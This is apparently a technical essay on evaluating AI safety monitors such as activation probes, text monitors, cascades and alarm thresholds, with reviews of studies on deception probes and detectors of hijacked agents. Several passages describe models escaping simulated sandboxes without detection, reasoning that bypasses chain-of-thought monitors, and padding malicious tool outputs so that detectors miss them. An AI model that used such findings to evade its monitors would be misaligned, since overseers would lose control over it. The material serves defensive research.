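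AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Those attempts exclude the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

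Better pretraining may continue the trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows.

If a model does 40 minutes of work without writing anything, a text monitor has to redo the work or judge the result without seeing it. This should make activations more valuable, and it is why Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with monitors that see only actions. But the AISI figures describe text monitors' failures, and a probe might miss the same escapes. Testing that would require running both kinds of monitor on the same attempts.

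### Choosing a text monitor for comparison

A developer should first ask whether two identical transcripts could ever need different labels. Identical requests for bomb-making instructions almost never would, so a capable text monitor might match any probe, and the reason to use a probe would be lower cost or better recall at a low false-positive rate. Identical denials of a hidden goal could need different labels, so a text monitor that sees only the denial is a weak baseline, and the self-report score is a much better one.

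The text monitor should also get all the context the monitored model had, including the system prompt and any written reasoning. The developer can then remove one piece at a time to see how much each helps. If a probe beats the text monitor only when the text monitor lacks the system prompt, providing the prompt may be easier than building a probe.

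## Test on new data and count every choice made

An elaborate monitor can look better than a linear probe when it isn't. Its developers may have tried many versions and reported the one that did best on the test data, partly by luck. The monitor may also have learned quirks of a dataset that don't occur in real use. More test cases from the same dataset reduce the effect of luck, but they won't show whether the monitor relies on those quirks.

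### The best of ten equal monitors

Suppose a developer builds ten versions of an elaborate monitor, with different layers, random seeds and architectures, and none is really any better than the linear probe. Because the test set is finite, each version's AUROC differs from the probe's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected gain of any one version is zero, but the expected gain of whichever version scores highest is

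1.54 × 0.01 ≈ 0.015

Here 1.54 is the average value of the highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, and this average grows slowly with more draws. Five layers, four pooling rules and three seeds make 60 versions, which gives a multiplier of 2.32. The expected gain is then 0.023, which is at least as large as many published gains over linear probes.

This calculation assumes the versions' errors are independent, but similar monitors tend to get the same cases wrong. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain from ten versions falls to 0.011.

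Choosing the version on validation data avoids this inflated gain, and the same rule should apply to tests on unfamiliar data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts and tested them on datasets left out of training. For most of the language models, Fomin chose the layer and token based on the probes' performance on those same datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven combinations of layer and token. About 7.5 of those 10.7 points came from a single dataset, on which accuracy was 59.9% at the best layer and 7.4% at the worst. The best layer for one large dataset may not be the best for another, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

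### Sampling error and the paired bootstrap

For a monitor with AUROC A, tested on n unsafe and n safe cases, the standard error is roughly

√( [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / n² )

Q₁ is the chance that two random unsafe cases both outscore the same safe one, which is approximately A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one unsafe case outscores two safe ones, approximately 2A²/(1 + A). With an AUROC of A = 0.91 and 250 cases of each kind, the standard error is about 0.014. The 95% interval is about 0.88 to 0.94, which includes many scores that a paper might present as an improvement.

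Comparing two such intervals is a poor way to compare two monitors, though. If the test set happens to contain some unusually subtle lies, both monitors' scores will probably fall, and the difference between them will change much less. The standard error of the difference is

0.0136 × √(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between the two monitors' errors in AUROC. If they run on separate test sets, r is zero and the standard error is 0.019. If they run on the same cases and r is 0.9, it is 0.006. A lead of 0.015 would mean very little in the first situation and would be fairly convincing in the second.

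A developer can get the interval without calculating r by using a paired bootstrap. The developer draws 250 unsafe and 250 safe cases at random from the test set, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The developer computes both monitors' AUROCs on that draw and records the difference. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the lead.

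In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) had many recorded runs of the same user tasks. Because runs of the same task are related, they drew whole tasks at random instead of single runs. When they had trained a detector several times, each draw also picked one of the trained copies, so the interval included variation from training. They used the Holm correction when making several comparisons. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on.

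None of this corrects for selection. If a developer picks the best of ten versions on the test set and then runs a paired bootstrap on the same cases, the interval will center on the inflated gain.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin's study shows how much a shared source can inflate a score. It combined 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and malicious instructions hidden in emails. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. A probe could do well on those 11 by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. It could do this easily, since a linear classifier trained on Llama's activations identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time.

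Ordinary cross-validation puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. These are the linear probes' AUROCs:

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
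| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Part of the drop may come from how the score is calculated. Each left-out dataset has its own probe, so the second column compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another, and the probes' scales may differ. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell. On the password attacks, it was 99.5% when training included other prompts from the same dataset and 79.4% when the whole dataset was left out.

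Whether more elaborate monitors beat the linear probe depended on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.912 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.841 for an MLP and 0.838 for a probe on sparse features. The test had so many prompts that the 95% intervals were narrow, at 0.911 to 0.915 for the linear probe and 0.836 to 0.841 for the sparse one. But on Gemma 3 27B, the sparse probe was more accurate than the linear one, at 76.2% against 68.3%. The intervals didn't account for this difference between models because they covered only the uncertainty from which prompts were in the test.

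The Gemma result could be misleading. The linear probe ranked prompts well there, with an AUROC of 0.920, so its low accuracy suggests that the fixed threshold of 0.5 was a poor choice for it. The sparse probe may have won only because the threshold suited it better.

Fomin tried removing the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the source dataset. This lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. Some directions seem to carry information about both the source and the attack. Six other fixes, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

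Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, since a new dataset can also contain unfamiliar attacks. The size of the drop also depends on how much the new data differ from the training data. Two of the datasets consist of direct requests for harmful content. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and 44.6% when both were left out. A developer whose datasets closely resemble each other should therefore leave out whole groups of similar datasets.

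### False alarms on sarcasm and acting

Another test for shortcuts uses harmless examples that look like unsafe ones. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, wrote such examples to test two linear deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained one probe on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and the other on role-played lies. In the new examples, the model was open about what it was doing, so any alarm was false.

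Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of answers when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game called Wrong Answers Only, or reciting a lie as an actor in rehearsal. They did better, flagging fewer than 36% of answers, when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role play flagged 96% of answers and the other probe flagged 4%.

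Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role play, false information or the general topic of deception, rather than an intent to deceive. The acting probably matters more than the falsehood in some cases, because a translated lie is as false as one an actor recites. The alien may have caused fewer alarms because some of its answers were true, such as when it named Russia as the largest country.

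False-positive rates depend on the threshold, so the probes might still score real lies higher than sarcasm. Gupta and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other probes. They didn't test any elaborate monitors. Running one on the same examples would help check whether its extra complexity helps it recognize deception or just the setting.

### Hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues studied agents that read a malicious instruction in an email or web page and start working for the attacker. Their detectors use the agent's tool calls instead of its activations, but the study is one of the clearest tests of how simple and complex detectors perform on new data.

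In an audit of 11 earlier evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and six evaluations included no test on a second benchmark or source. In real use, attacks are probably much rarer, and agents often get new tools.

Most of the training data came from AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs in five domains, such as banking and email. The simplest detector was a logistic regression on ten features of a run, including its length and the number of different tools used. A second regression added the number of times the agent called each tool. A GRU, the kind of recurrent network that did well on robots, took the sequence of tool names and the same ten features as input.

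On the standard test, the GRU had an AUROC of 0.936, against 0.879 for the regression with tool counts. It also raised fewer false alarms. If 20 of every 1,000 runs are hijacked, and thresholds are set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, the regression flags about 203 runs, of which 15 are real attacks. The GRU flags about 58, of which 14 are real, so about three-quarters of its flags are still false alarms.

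These numbers also depend on which harmless runs the test includes. When all the harmless runs were ordinary, 11.7% of the regression's alarms were correct. When they were all difficult cases that resembled attacks, only 3.9% were.

The next table compares AUROCs as the test data become less familiar. The third column averages five tests, each leaving out one domain and all its tools. The last two columns use AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with recorded runs of real models.

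| Detector | AgentDrift, standard test | AgentDrift, new domain | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, ten features | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Regression with tool counts | 0.879 | 0.798 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| GRU | 0.936 | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Transformer on text embeddings | 0.998 | 0.934 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
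| Prompted Llama 3.3 70B (no training) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.930 | – |

The GRU scored lower than both regressions in all five new domains. It has a separate vector for each tool in its vocabulary and one shared vector for any other tool. Every tool in the training data was in the vocabulary, so the GRU never learned to use the shared vector. When Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names at random, the GRU stopped beating the regression that used tool counts when the share of unfamiliar tool calls reached a point between 22% and 52%.

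Much of this was easy to fix. Replacing 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training raised the GRU's average on new domains from 0.693 to 0.808, with no loss on the standard test. But the GRU still did slightly worse than the ten-feature regression in every domain. Activation monitors don't have this flaw, but they can have trouble with other inputs missing from training, as the Gemini probes did with long prompts.

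No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The last column shows that the same kinds of detector could learn AgentDojo when trained on it, so the task wasn't impossible. The benchmarks differ in tools, attacks, labels and other ways, and the study can't show which difference caused the failure.

Both benchmarks contain strong shortcuts, like those that the text control in *PARALLAX* exposed. In AgentDrift, "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training runs but only 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A word-count classifier trained on either benchmark therefore scores almost perfectly on it but learns little that applies to the other.

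An attacker can exploit some of these shortcuts. The detectors had learned that tool outputs tend to be shorter in hijacked runs. Adding 1,200 characters to the malicious tool outputs cut the recall of the regression with tool counts from 77% to 3% and the GRU's from 68% to 0%. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.

The prompted language model still worked on AgentDojo, where it scored 0.930. It receives the user's request and the agent's actions, and judges whether each action serves the request. The score may be a little high, because Meta, which wrote the prompt, had evaluated that prompt on AgentDojo. If 2% of runs were attacks, more than 90% of the model's alarms would still be false.

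### Are small gains worth having?

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that the small gains of complex classifiers often disappear in practice. Hand measured how much of the possible improvement a simple linear classifier achieves:

(default error − linear error) / (default error − best error)

The default classifier puts every item in the most common class. On one image dataset, its error was 76%, compared with 8.3% for the linear classifier and 1.4% for the best published method. The linear classifier therefore achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over the default. On ten randomly chosen datasets, this share ranged from 85% to 100%. Hand argued that the gains beyond a linear classifier rely on fine details of the training data, which are the most likely to change.

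Hand's main example was a British bank's records of personal loans from 1993 to 1997. He trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on half of the first 5,000 customers, then applied them to later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would have learned the outcomes it needed to train either classifier at about the same point, so the tree's advantage would have been fading by the time the bank could use it.

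The journal published several replies. In one of them, *Comment*, Friedman (2006) pointed out that the linear classifier made nearly six times as many errors as the best method on the same image dataset. If a machine misreads twice as many zip codes, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepted this for stable problems such as reading zip codes. But where the data shift, he wouldn't put much trust even in a tenfold reduction in the error rate, from 0.1% to 0.01%. He added that statistical significance doesn't help if the data come from the wrong distribution.

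Friedman also denied that older methods work better when the data changes. Developers can simplify a modern classifier by increasing its penalty for complexity, and if they expect the data to shift, they should use a larger penalty than the one cross-validation selects. The same applies to linear probes, since a penalty chosen on familiar data will probably be too weak for unfamiliar data.

Stine (2006), in *Comment*, wanted more real cases of complex models failing. He also built an example in which four variables together predict an outcome perfectly, but the first three explain only 24% of its variation. A developer who stopped after the first variable, which explains 3%, would never discover that all four together predict the outcome perfectly. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, mostly agreed with Hand and recommended trying the simplest rule first. But in Holte's own results,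 the second level of a decision tree improved accuracy more than the first on 4 of 15 datasets.

Holte added that some uncertainty about future use is manageable. A developer who doesn't know how common attacks will be, or how serious each kind of mistake will be, can compare two monitors across every combination of the two. A small gain that holds across the plausible range is worth having. The comparison doesn't help when the attacks themselves change.

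Credit scoring gives Hand's argument some practical support. Lenders regularly investigate new methods but rarely adopt them, according to Hand's summary of Gayler's *Comment* (2006).

The recent results only partly fit Hand's argument. The GRU lost its lead on new tools, but the transformer and the word-count detector, which can use up to 50,000 features, still beat the ten-feature regression in the new domains. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial classifier also kept its lead on unfamiliar prompts. Complexity doesn't always make a detector fragile, so a developer has to measure the gain on new data instead of assuming it will shrink.

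Even a monitor that passes all these tests can lose its signal when someone optimizes a model against it.

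## Combine monitors

Developers can combine a linear probe with a text monitor by averaging their scores, which can catch more unsafe cases than either one alone. Or they can use the probe's score to select which cases the text monitor reviews, which can cut the text monitor's compute to a few percent of what reviewing every case would take. The pair is therefore a hard baseline for an elaborate monitor to beat.

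### Why averaging helps

A monitor's score is part signal and part error, where error is whatever pushes the score of a particular case too high or too low. Suppose k monitors carry the same signal, their errors all have variance σ², and any two monitors' errors have correlation r. Averaging the scores leaves the signal unchanged. The variance of the average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

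[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

For two monitors with r = 0.9, the variance falls to 0.95 of its original value. With r = 0.3, it falls to 0.65. Adding monitors can never reduce the variance below r times its original value, so two monitors with r = 0.3 reduce it more than a hundred with r = 0.9.

If scores are normally distributed and unsafe cases average two standard deviations above safe ones, a single monitor has an AUROC of 0.921. Averaging the scores of two such monitors raises it to 0.927 if their scores have a correlation of 0.9 within both the safe and unsafe groups, and to 0.960 if the correlation is 0.3. The correlation is probably closer to 0.9 for two linear probes on neighboring layers, and closer to 0.3 for a probe and a text monitor. The scores of a probe and a text monitor need a common scale before averaging, because a probe outputs log-odds and a text monitor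 may output a rating from 0 to 100.

Averaging can also hurt. If the second monitor has four times the error variance of the first and their errors correlate at r = 0.3, the average has 1.55 times the error variance of the first monitor alone.

### The forecast combination puzzle

When monitors differ in quality, the better one should get more weight. The economists Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts in 1969. As Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, write it, the weight on the first forecast is

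w = (σ₂² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

where c is the covariance of the two errors. Suppose the error variances are 1 and 1.5 and the correlation is 0.3. The best weight is 0.64, which gives an error variance of 0.773, while equal weights give 0.809. But a developer has to estimate the weight from data. If the estimate comes out at 0.80, the variance is 0.818, and equal weights would have been better.

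In practice, equal weights often match or beat estimated ones. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews 50 years of research and finds that most explanations attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that an estimated weight is often further from the best weight than an equal one is.

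The best weights may also be close to equal. They are exactly equal if all the forecasts have the same error variance and every pair of errors has the same covariance. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) treats equal performance as a plausible default when a forecaster is unsure which forecasts are better.

Some researchers dispute the estimation-error explanation. Wang and colleagues describe work by Zischke and others showing that, in large samples, the variability comes from fitting the forecasting models, and estimating the weights adds none. Frazier and colleagues argue that standard tests often miss real differences. In their simulations with a best weight of 0.25 and fewer than 1,000 observations, tests detected the advantage over equal weights less than half the time.

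Test sets for monitors often contain far fewer unsafe cases than that, so a developer can rarely show that tuned weights are better. Equal weights are the sensible default for monitors of similar quality.

### Diversity and skill

The variance formula seems to imply that we should combine monitors that disagree. Jha (2026) tested this idea in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, using 24 open-weight language models to look for hidden backdoors in Python programs. Koran and colleagues had earlier found that 94.6% of diverse groups of five monitors built on GPT-4.1-mini beat a single GPT-4.1 call at about the same cost.

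Jha measured how much combining each pair of monitors improved on the better of the two. The correlation between the two monitors' scores on attacks barely predicted this improvement (rank correlation 0.05). Two monitors can agree because both find the easy backdoors or because they make the same mistakes. Agreement on easy backdoors was associated with smaller gains (−0.25) and shared mistakes with larger ones (+0.26), so the two effects canceled out.

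The result for shared mistakes is the opposite of what the formula predicts. But the formula assumes equally good monitors, and the ones tested ranged from worse than guessing to fairly good. Jha does not explain what caused the result.

Skill was a better predictor of the gain from averaging two monitors, which shrank as the monitors got better (−0.66). On new data, no method of choosing groups of monitors by their correlations beat the single best monitor. All 24 were text monitors, however, so the study doesn't test whether adding a probe to a text monitor helps.

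### How a cascade works

Averaging requires running every monitor on every case. A cascade runs the expensive monitor only when the cheap one is unsure:

1. The probe scores every case.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the cascade treats the case as safe.
3. If the score is above an upper threshold, the cascade flags the case.
4. If the score is in between, the text monitor decides.

The average cost per case is

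cost of probe + f × cost of text monitor

where f is the share of cases that reach the text monitor. If the text monitor costs 1 per case, the probe costs 0.0001 and f is 5%, the total is 0.0501. Almost all of that is the text monitor, so the developer controls the cost mainly by controlling f.

Some cascades have no upper threshold, so they catch an attack only if the probe sends it to the text monitor and the text monitor also flags it. If the probe sends 95% of attacks to the text monitor, and the text monitor would catch 90% of all attacks on its own, the cascade catches between 85% and 90%. The lower threshold should therefore be low enough that the probe sends on nearly every attack. Cascades also give attackers a new target, because an attack that fools the probe never reaches the text monitor.

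### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues run their rolling-window attention probe before Gemini 2.5 Flash. To find good thresholds, they start by sending every case to Flash, then use the probe instead to classify the lowest-scoring cases as safe and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. They favor whichever end of the score range adds less error per Flash call avoided.

The best cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone. Sending more cases to Flash raised the error, since the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results at every cost level.

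Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. This is hard to reconcile with sending 8% of prompts to Flash, which would cost about one twelfth as much as sending them all if every prompt cost the same. An appendix gives the share as about 3% instead. The one-fiftieth figure may describe a cascade with different thresholds, or the prompts that reached Flash may have been shorter than average.

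The advantage over Flash is uncertain too, because the error bars are wide and most of the cascades' 95% intervals overlap. The published curve also comes from trying thresholds on the test data. Kramár and colleagues consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it still favors the cascade slightly.

### Anthropic's cheap monitors

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Anthropic, 2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied how large a separate classifier has to be to match a probe. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons, and compared them with classifiers of several sizes. They scored performance with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lower rates.

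They also tried partial fine-tuning, which retrains a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier and reuses the computation from the earlier layers. The costs below are percentages of the cost of running the main model. The cost figures for the retrained layer and for the probes without an added question are illustrative, because the real figures are confidential.

| Monitor | Cost | Performance |
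|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe with an appended question | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to a classifier costing 25% |

Retraining two to sixteen layers brought no clear further improvement. The smaller classifiers might have done better with more training data, so the table may overstate the advantage of the probes and the retrained layer over them.

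Cunningham and colleagues then used each monitor as the first stage of a cascade and a full-size classifier as the second. The best cascades needed less than a tenth of the computation of the full-size classifier alone, without a significant loss in performance. Some performed slightly better than it did, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the first stage removed more false alarms than real attacks.

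The retrained layer, an elaborate monitor, clearly beat the linear probes when used alone. It was also generally the better first stage in a cascade. But when the whole cascade had to use less than 5% of the full-size classifier's compute, the moving-average probe was the better first stage, because the retrained layer used most of the allowed compute before the second stage ran.

None of these tests involved attackers who were trying to fool these particular monitors.

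### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's later system combines averaging with a cascade. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start with a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude at once and scores the conversation as the model writes. They changed the training in two ways. The probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token can't trigger an alarm. The loss also gives each position a weight proportional to

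exp(averaged score at that position)

This weighting addresses the same labelling problem that Park and colleagues had with robots. Each conversation has a single label, so ordinary training would push the probe to score the harmless part of a harmful conversation as harmful. With the new weights, a position that scores −2 counts only 1/55 as much as one that scores 2, so giving the harmless part a low score adds little to the training loss. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets a large weight.

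Each change helped, and the two together worked best. Reading fewer layers made the probe worse. On recorded jailbreaks, the full probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Averaging the Haiku classifier with the probe worked better than averaging it with a second classifier about a third its size. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe making different errors, since its scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. Jha's results are a reason for caution about that explanation. The probe was also more accurate than the smaller classifier, which could account for some of the gain. The researchers tuned the weights on the test data, but equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

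In the production system, the probe runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The final score for those cases is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares the system's compute use with that of earlier systems.

| System | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% |
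| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier averaged | 3.5% |

The drop from 150% to 3.5% is a factor of about 40, but the probe accounts for only part of it, because a more efficient classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three. The fairer comparison is with the cascade of two classifiers, which ran a smaller classifier on all traffic and a larger one on about 10%. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the smaller one takes about 0.33 and the cascade takes 0.43. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute, and passing 5.5% of traffic to the larger one, reduces the total to 0.055, about an eighth of what the cascade used.

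### A combination that failed

Combining detectors doesn't always help. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a logistic regression on the scores of four hallucination detectors, including DRIFT, a method known as stacking. These are the AUROCs on three of their datasets:

| Dataset | Best of the four detectors | Stack |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.729 | 0.698 |
| RAGTruth | 0.571 | 0.509 |
| HaluBench | 0.966 | 0.956 |

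The paper lists a gain of 0.041 on HaluBench, but that figure compares the stack only with DRIFT. Another of the four detectors, used alone, scored higher than the stack.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu think combining weak detectors amplified their noise. On TruthfulQA, two of the four detectors scored only 0.54, and on RAGTruth none did much better than chance. They don't report a simple average, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from estimating the weights.

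### The comparison an elaborate monitor should face

A paper that proposes an elaborate monitor should compare it with a linear probe and a text monitor that together use the same amount of compute. If the elaborate monitor uses 5% as much compute as the text monitor, the linear probe can send just under 5% of cases to the text monitor. For those cases, the developer should try both averaging the two scores and using the text monitor's score alone.

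Many elaborate probes cost so little to run that a budget matching their cost would leave almost nothing for a text monitor. The developer can then build two cascades with the same text monitor, one starting with the elaborate probe and the other with the linear probe. Both probes should pass the same share of cases to the text monitor, so that the cascades cost nearly the same.

The elaborate probe's advantage may shrink in this test, because the text monitor can correct some of the linear probe's mistakes, though only in cases that reach it. For example, a cascade built on the mean-pooled linear probe for Gemini would probably dismiss most long attacks before they reached Flash. Kramár and colleagues built their cascade on the rolling-window probe, so their results don't show whether a better linear probe could have replaced it.

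## Set the alarm threshold

A developer has to choose the score at which a monitor raises an alarm, whether the monitor works alone or is the first stage of a cascade. AUROC is a poor guide to this choice because the monitor with the better AUROC can be the worse alarm at a threshold that is practical for the company, as in the ten-case example in the introduction.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

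Suppose one request in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 64% of unsafe requests and flags 1% of safe ones. (The best probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on Kimi K3 did about this well, though they scored single steps instead of requests.) In a million requests, the monitor catches 64 of the 100 unsafe ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. So only 64 of its 10,063 alarms, about 0.6%, are real.

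The general formula, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses to score monitors, is

share of alarms that are real = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of requests that are unsafe, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate.

| Situation | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.6% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 6% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 39% |
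| One request in 100 is unsafe | 39% |

Perfect recall would catch another 36 attacks, but reviewers would still spend 99% of their time on safe requests unless the false-positive rate were much lower.

Whether 0.6% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. This monitor raises 156 false alarms for each attack it catches. That may be fine if an alarm only sends the request to a text monitor, but not if it locks a customer's account. In the email-filtering example in *ConformalGuard* (2026), a 1% false-positive rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts.

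### What counts as one false alarm

If a monitor scores an agent at every step and any alarm stops the whole task, the false alarm rate that matters is the rate per task. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps, as it does with the number of tokens in a long input. If each step of a safe task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep the rate at 5% for a ten-step task, the developer would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

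Real steps are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-positive rate per step can mean false alarms on anywhere from 5% to 50% of ten-step tasks. The figure is 5% if the same tasks trigger an alarm at every step, and 50% if no task triggers more than one. Two monitors with the same false-positive rate per step can therefore interrupt very different numbers of tasks.

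*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that detects when an agent running on Qwen3-32B leaks information. At one threshold, the probe flagged 5% of calls in harmless runs. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of those runs would have had at least one, but they clustered, so only 59% did. That is still far too many for a monitor that halts the agent. A stricter threshold, set per run, caught only 26% of the leaking runs by their first leak.

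The developer sets a per-task threshold using only the highest score from each safe task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for model outputs, where a false alarm anywhere in a safe output counts as a false alarm for the whole output.

### Calibrating on safe cases

If you set the threshold so that 5% of a sample of safe cases exceed it, the true false-positive rate can still be above 5%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated this method 1,000 times with about 500 safe cases each. The true rate was above 5% in roughly half of the simulations, because those samples happened to contain too few high-scoring safe cases.

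A more cautious rule sets the threshold at the highest score among n safe cases. Let c be the score that exactly 5% of all safe cases exceed. The rule fails only if its threshold is below c, which requires all n calibration cases to score below c. Each does so with probability 0.95, so if the cases are independent,

chance of failure = 0.95ⁿ

With 58 cases this is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. A developer therefore needs at least 59 independent safe cases to certify a 5% rate with 95% confidence. With fewer, even the highest score is too low a threshold to give that assurance. For a target rate α and an acceptable chance of failure δ, the requirement is

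n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Target false-positive rate | Safe cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

(Tong and colleagues print 45 for the 10% rate, but their own formula gives 29.)

These are minimums, and a threshold at the highest safe score may miss many attacks. More safe cases allow a lower threshold. With 372 cases, a threshold at the twelfth-highest score certifies a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, so 11 calibration cases can exceed it. Simply letting 5% of the calibration cases exceed the threshold would have allowed 18.

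Some monitors come with a weaker guarantee, which Schirmer and colleagues call control in expectation. It keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% on average across the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. This requires only 19 safe cases, with the threshold set at their highest score. But there is then a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the developer's actual false-positive rate is above 5%.

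Either guarantee requires calibration cases that resemble the ones the monitor will be used on. No number of short calibration prompts would have revealed that the Gemini probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The cases also have to be separate from the training data. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* found that a threshold set on training runs did not carry over to new ones. Ten runs of the same task count as one case, because their scores are likely to be similar.

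### Four monitors at a fixed threshold

Gao tested what happens when a developer fixes thresholds this way and then applies them to new data. The tests follow what Gao calls an Operational Validity Contract, which fixes eight things in advance:

- what the monitor predicts
- what information a text baseline may use
- which cases are too closely related to appear in both training and test data
- when the monitor reads the activations
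- what a single alarm covers, such as a step or a task
- which baseline it has to beat
- how to set the threshold
- what alarms and monitoring cost

A result applies only to the combination tested. For example, if a monitor was tested only on single attempts at a task, its false-positive rate for users who retry is unknown.

Gao applied the contract to four prediction problems. The first used McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. In the second, the monitor predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request. In the third, which used AgentDojo, the monitor predicted whether an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out an attacker's instruction. In the fourth, the monitor predicted whether a web agent would fail at a task in customer-management software.

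Each problem had a text baseline and a monitor that combined the same text information with activations. For the 5% and 10% settings, Gao used separate safe cases to certify thresholds at those false-positive rates.

| Problem | Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 5% setting | Recall at 10% setting | Actual false positives at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Text | 0.940 | 38% | 67% | 5.0% |
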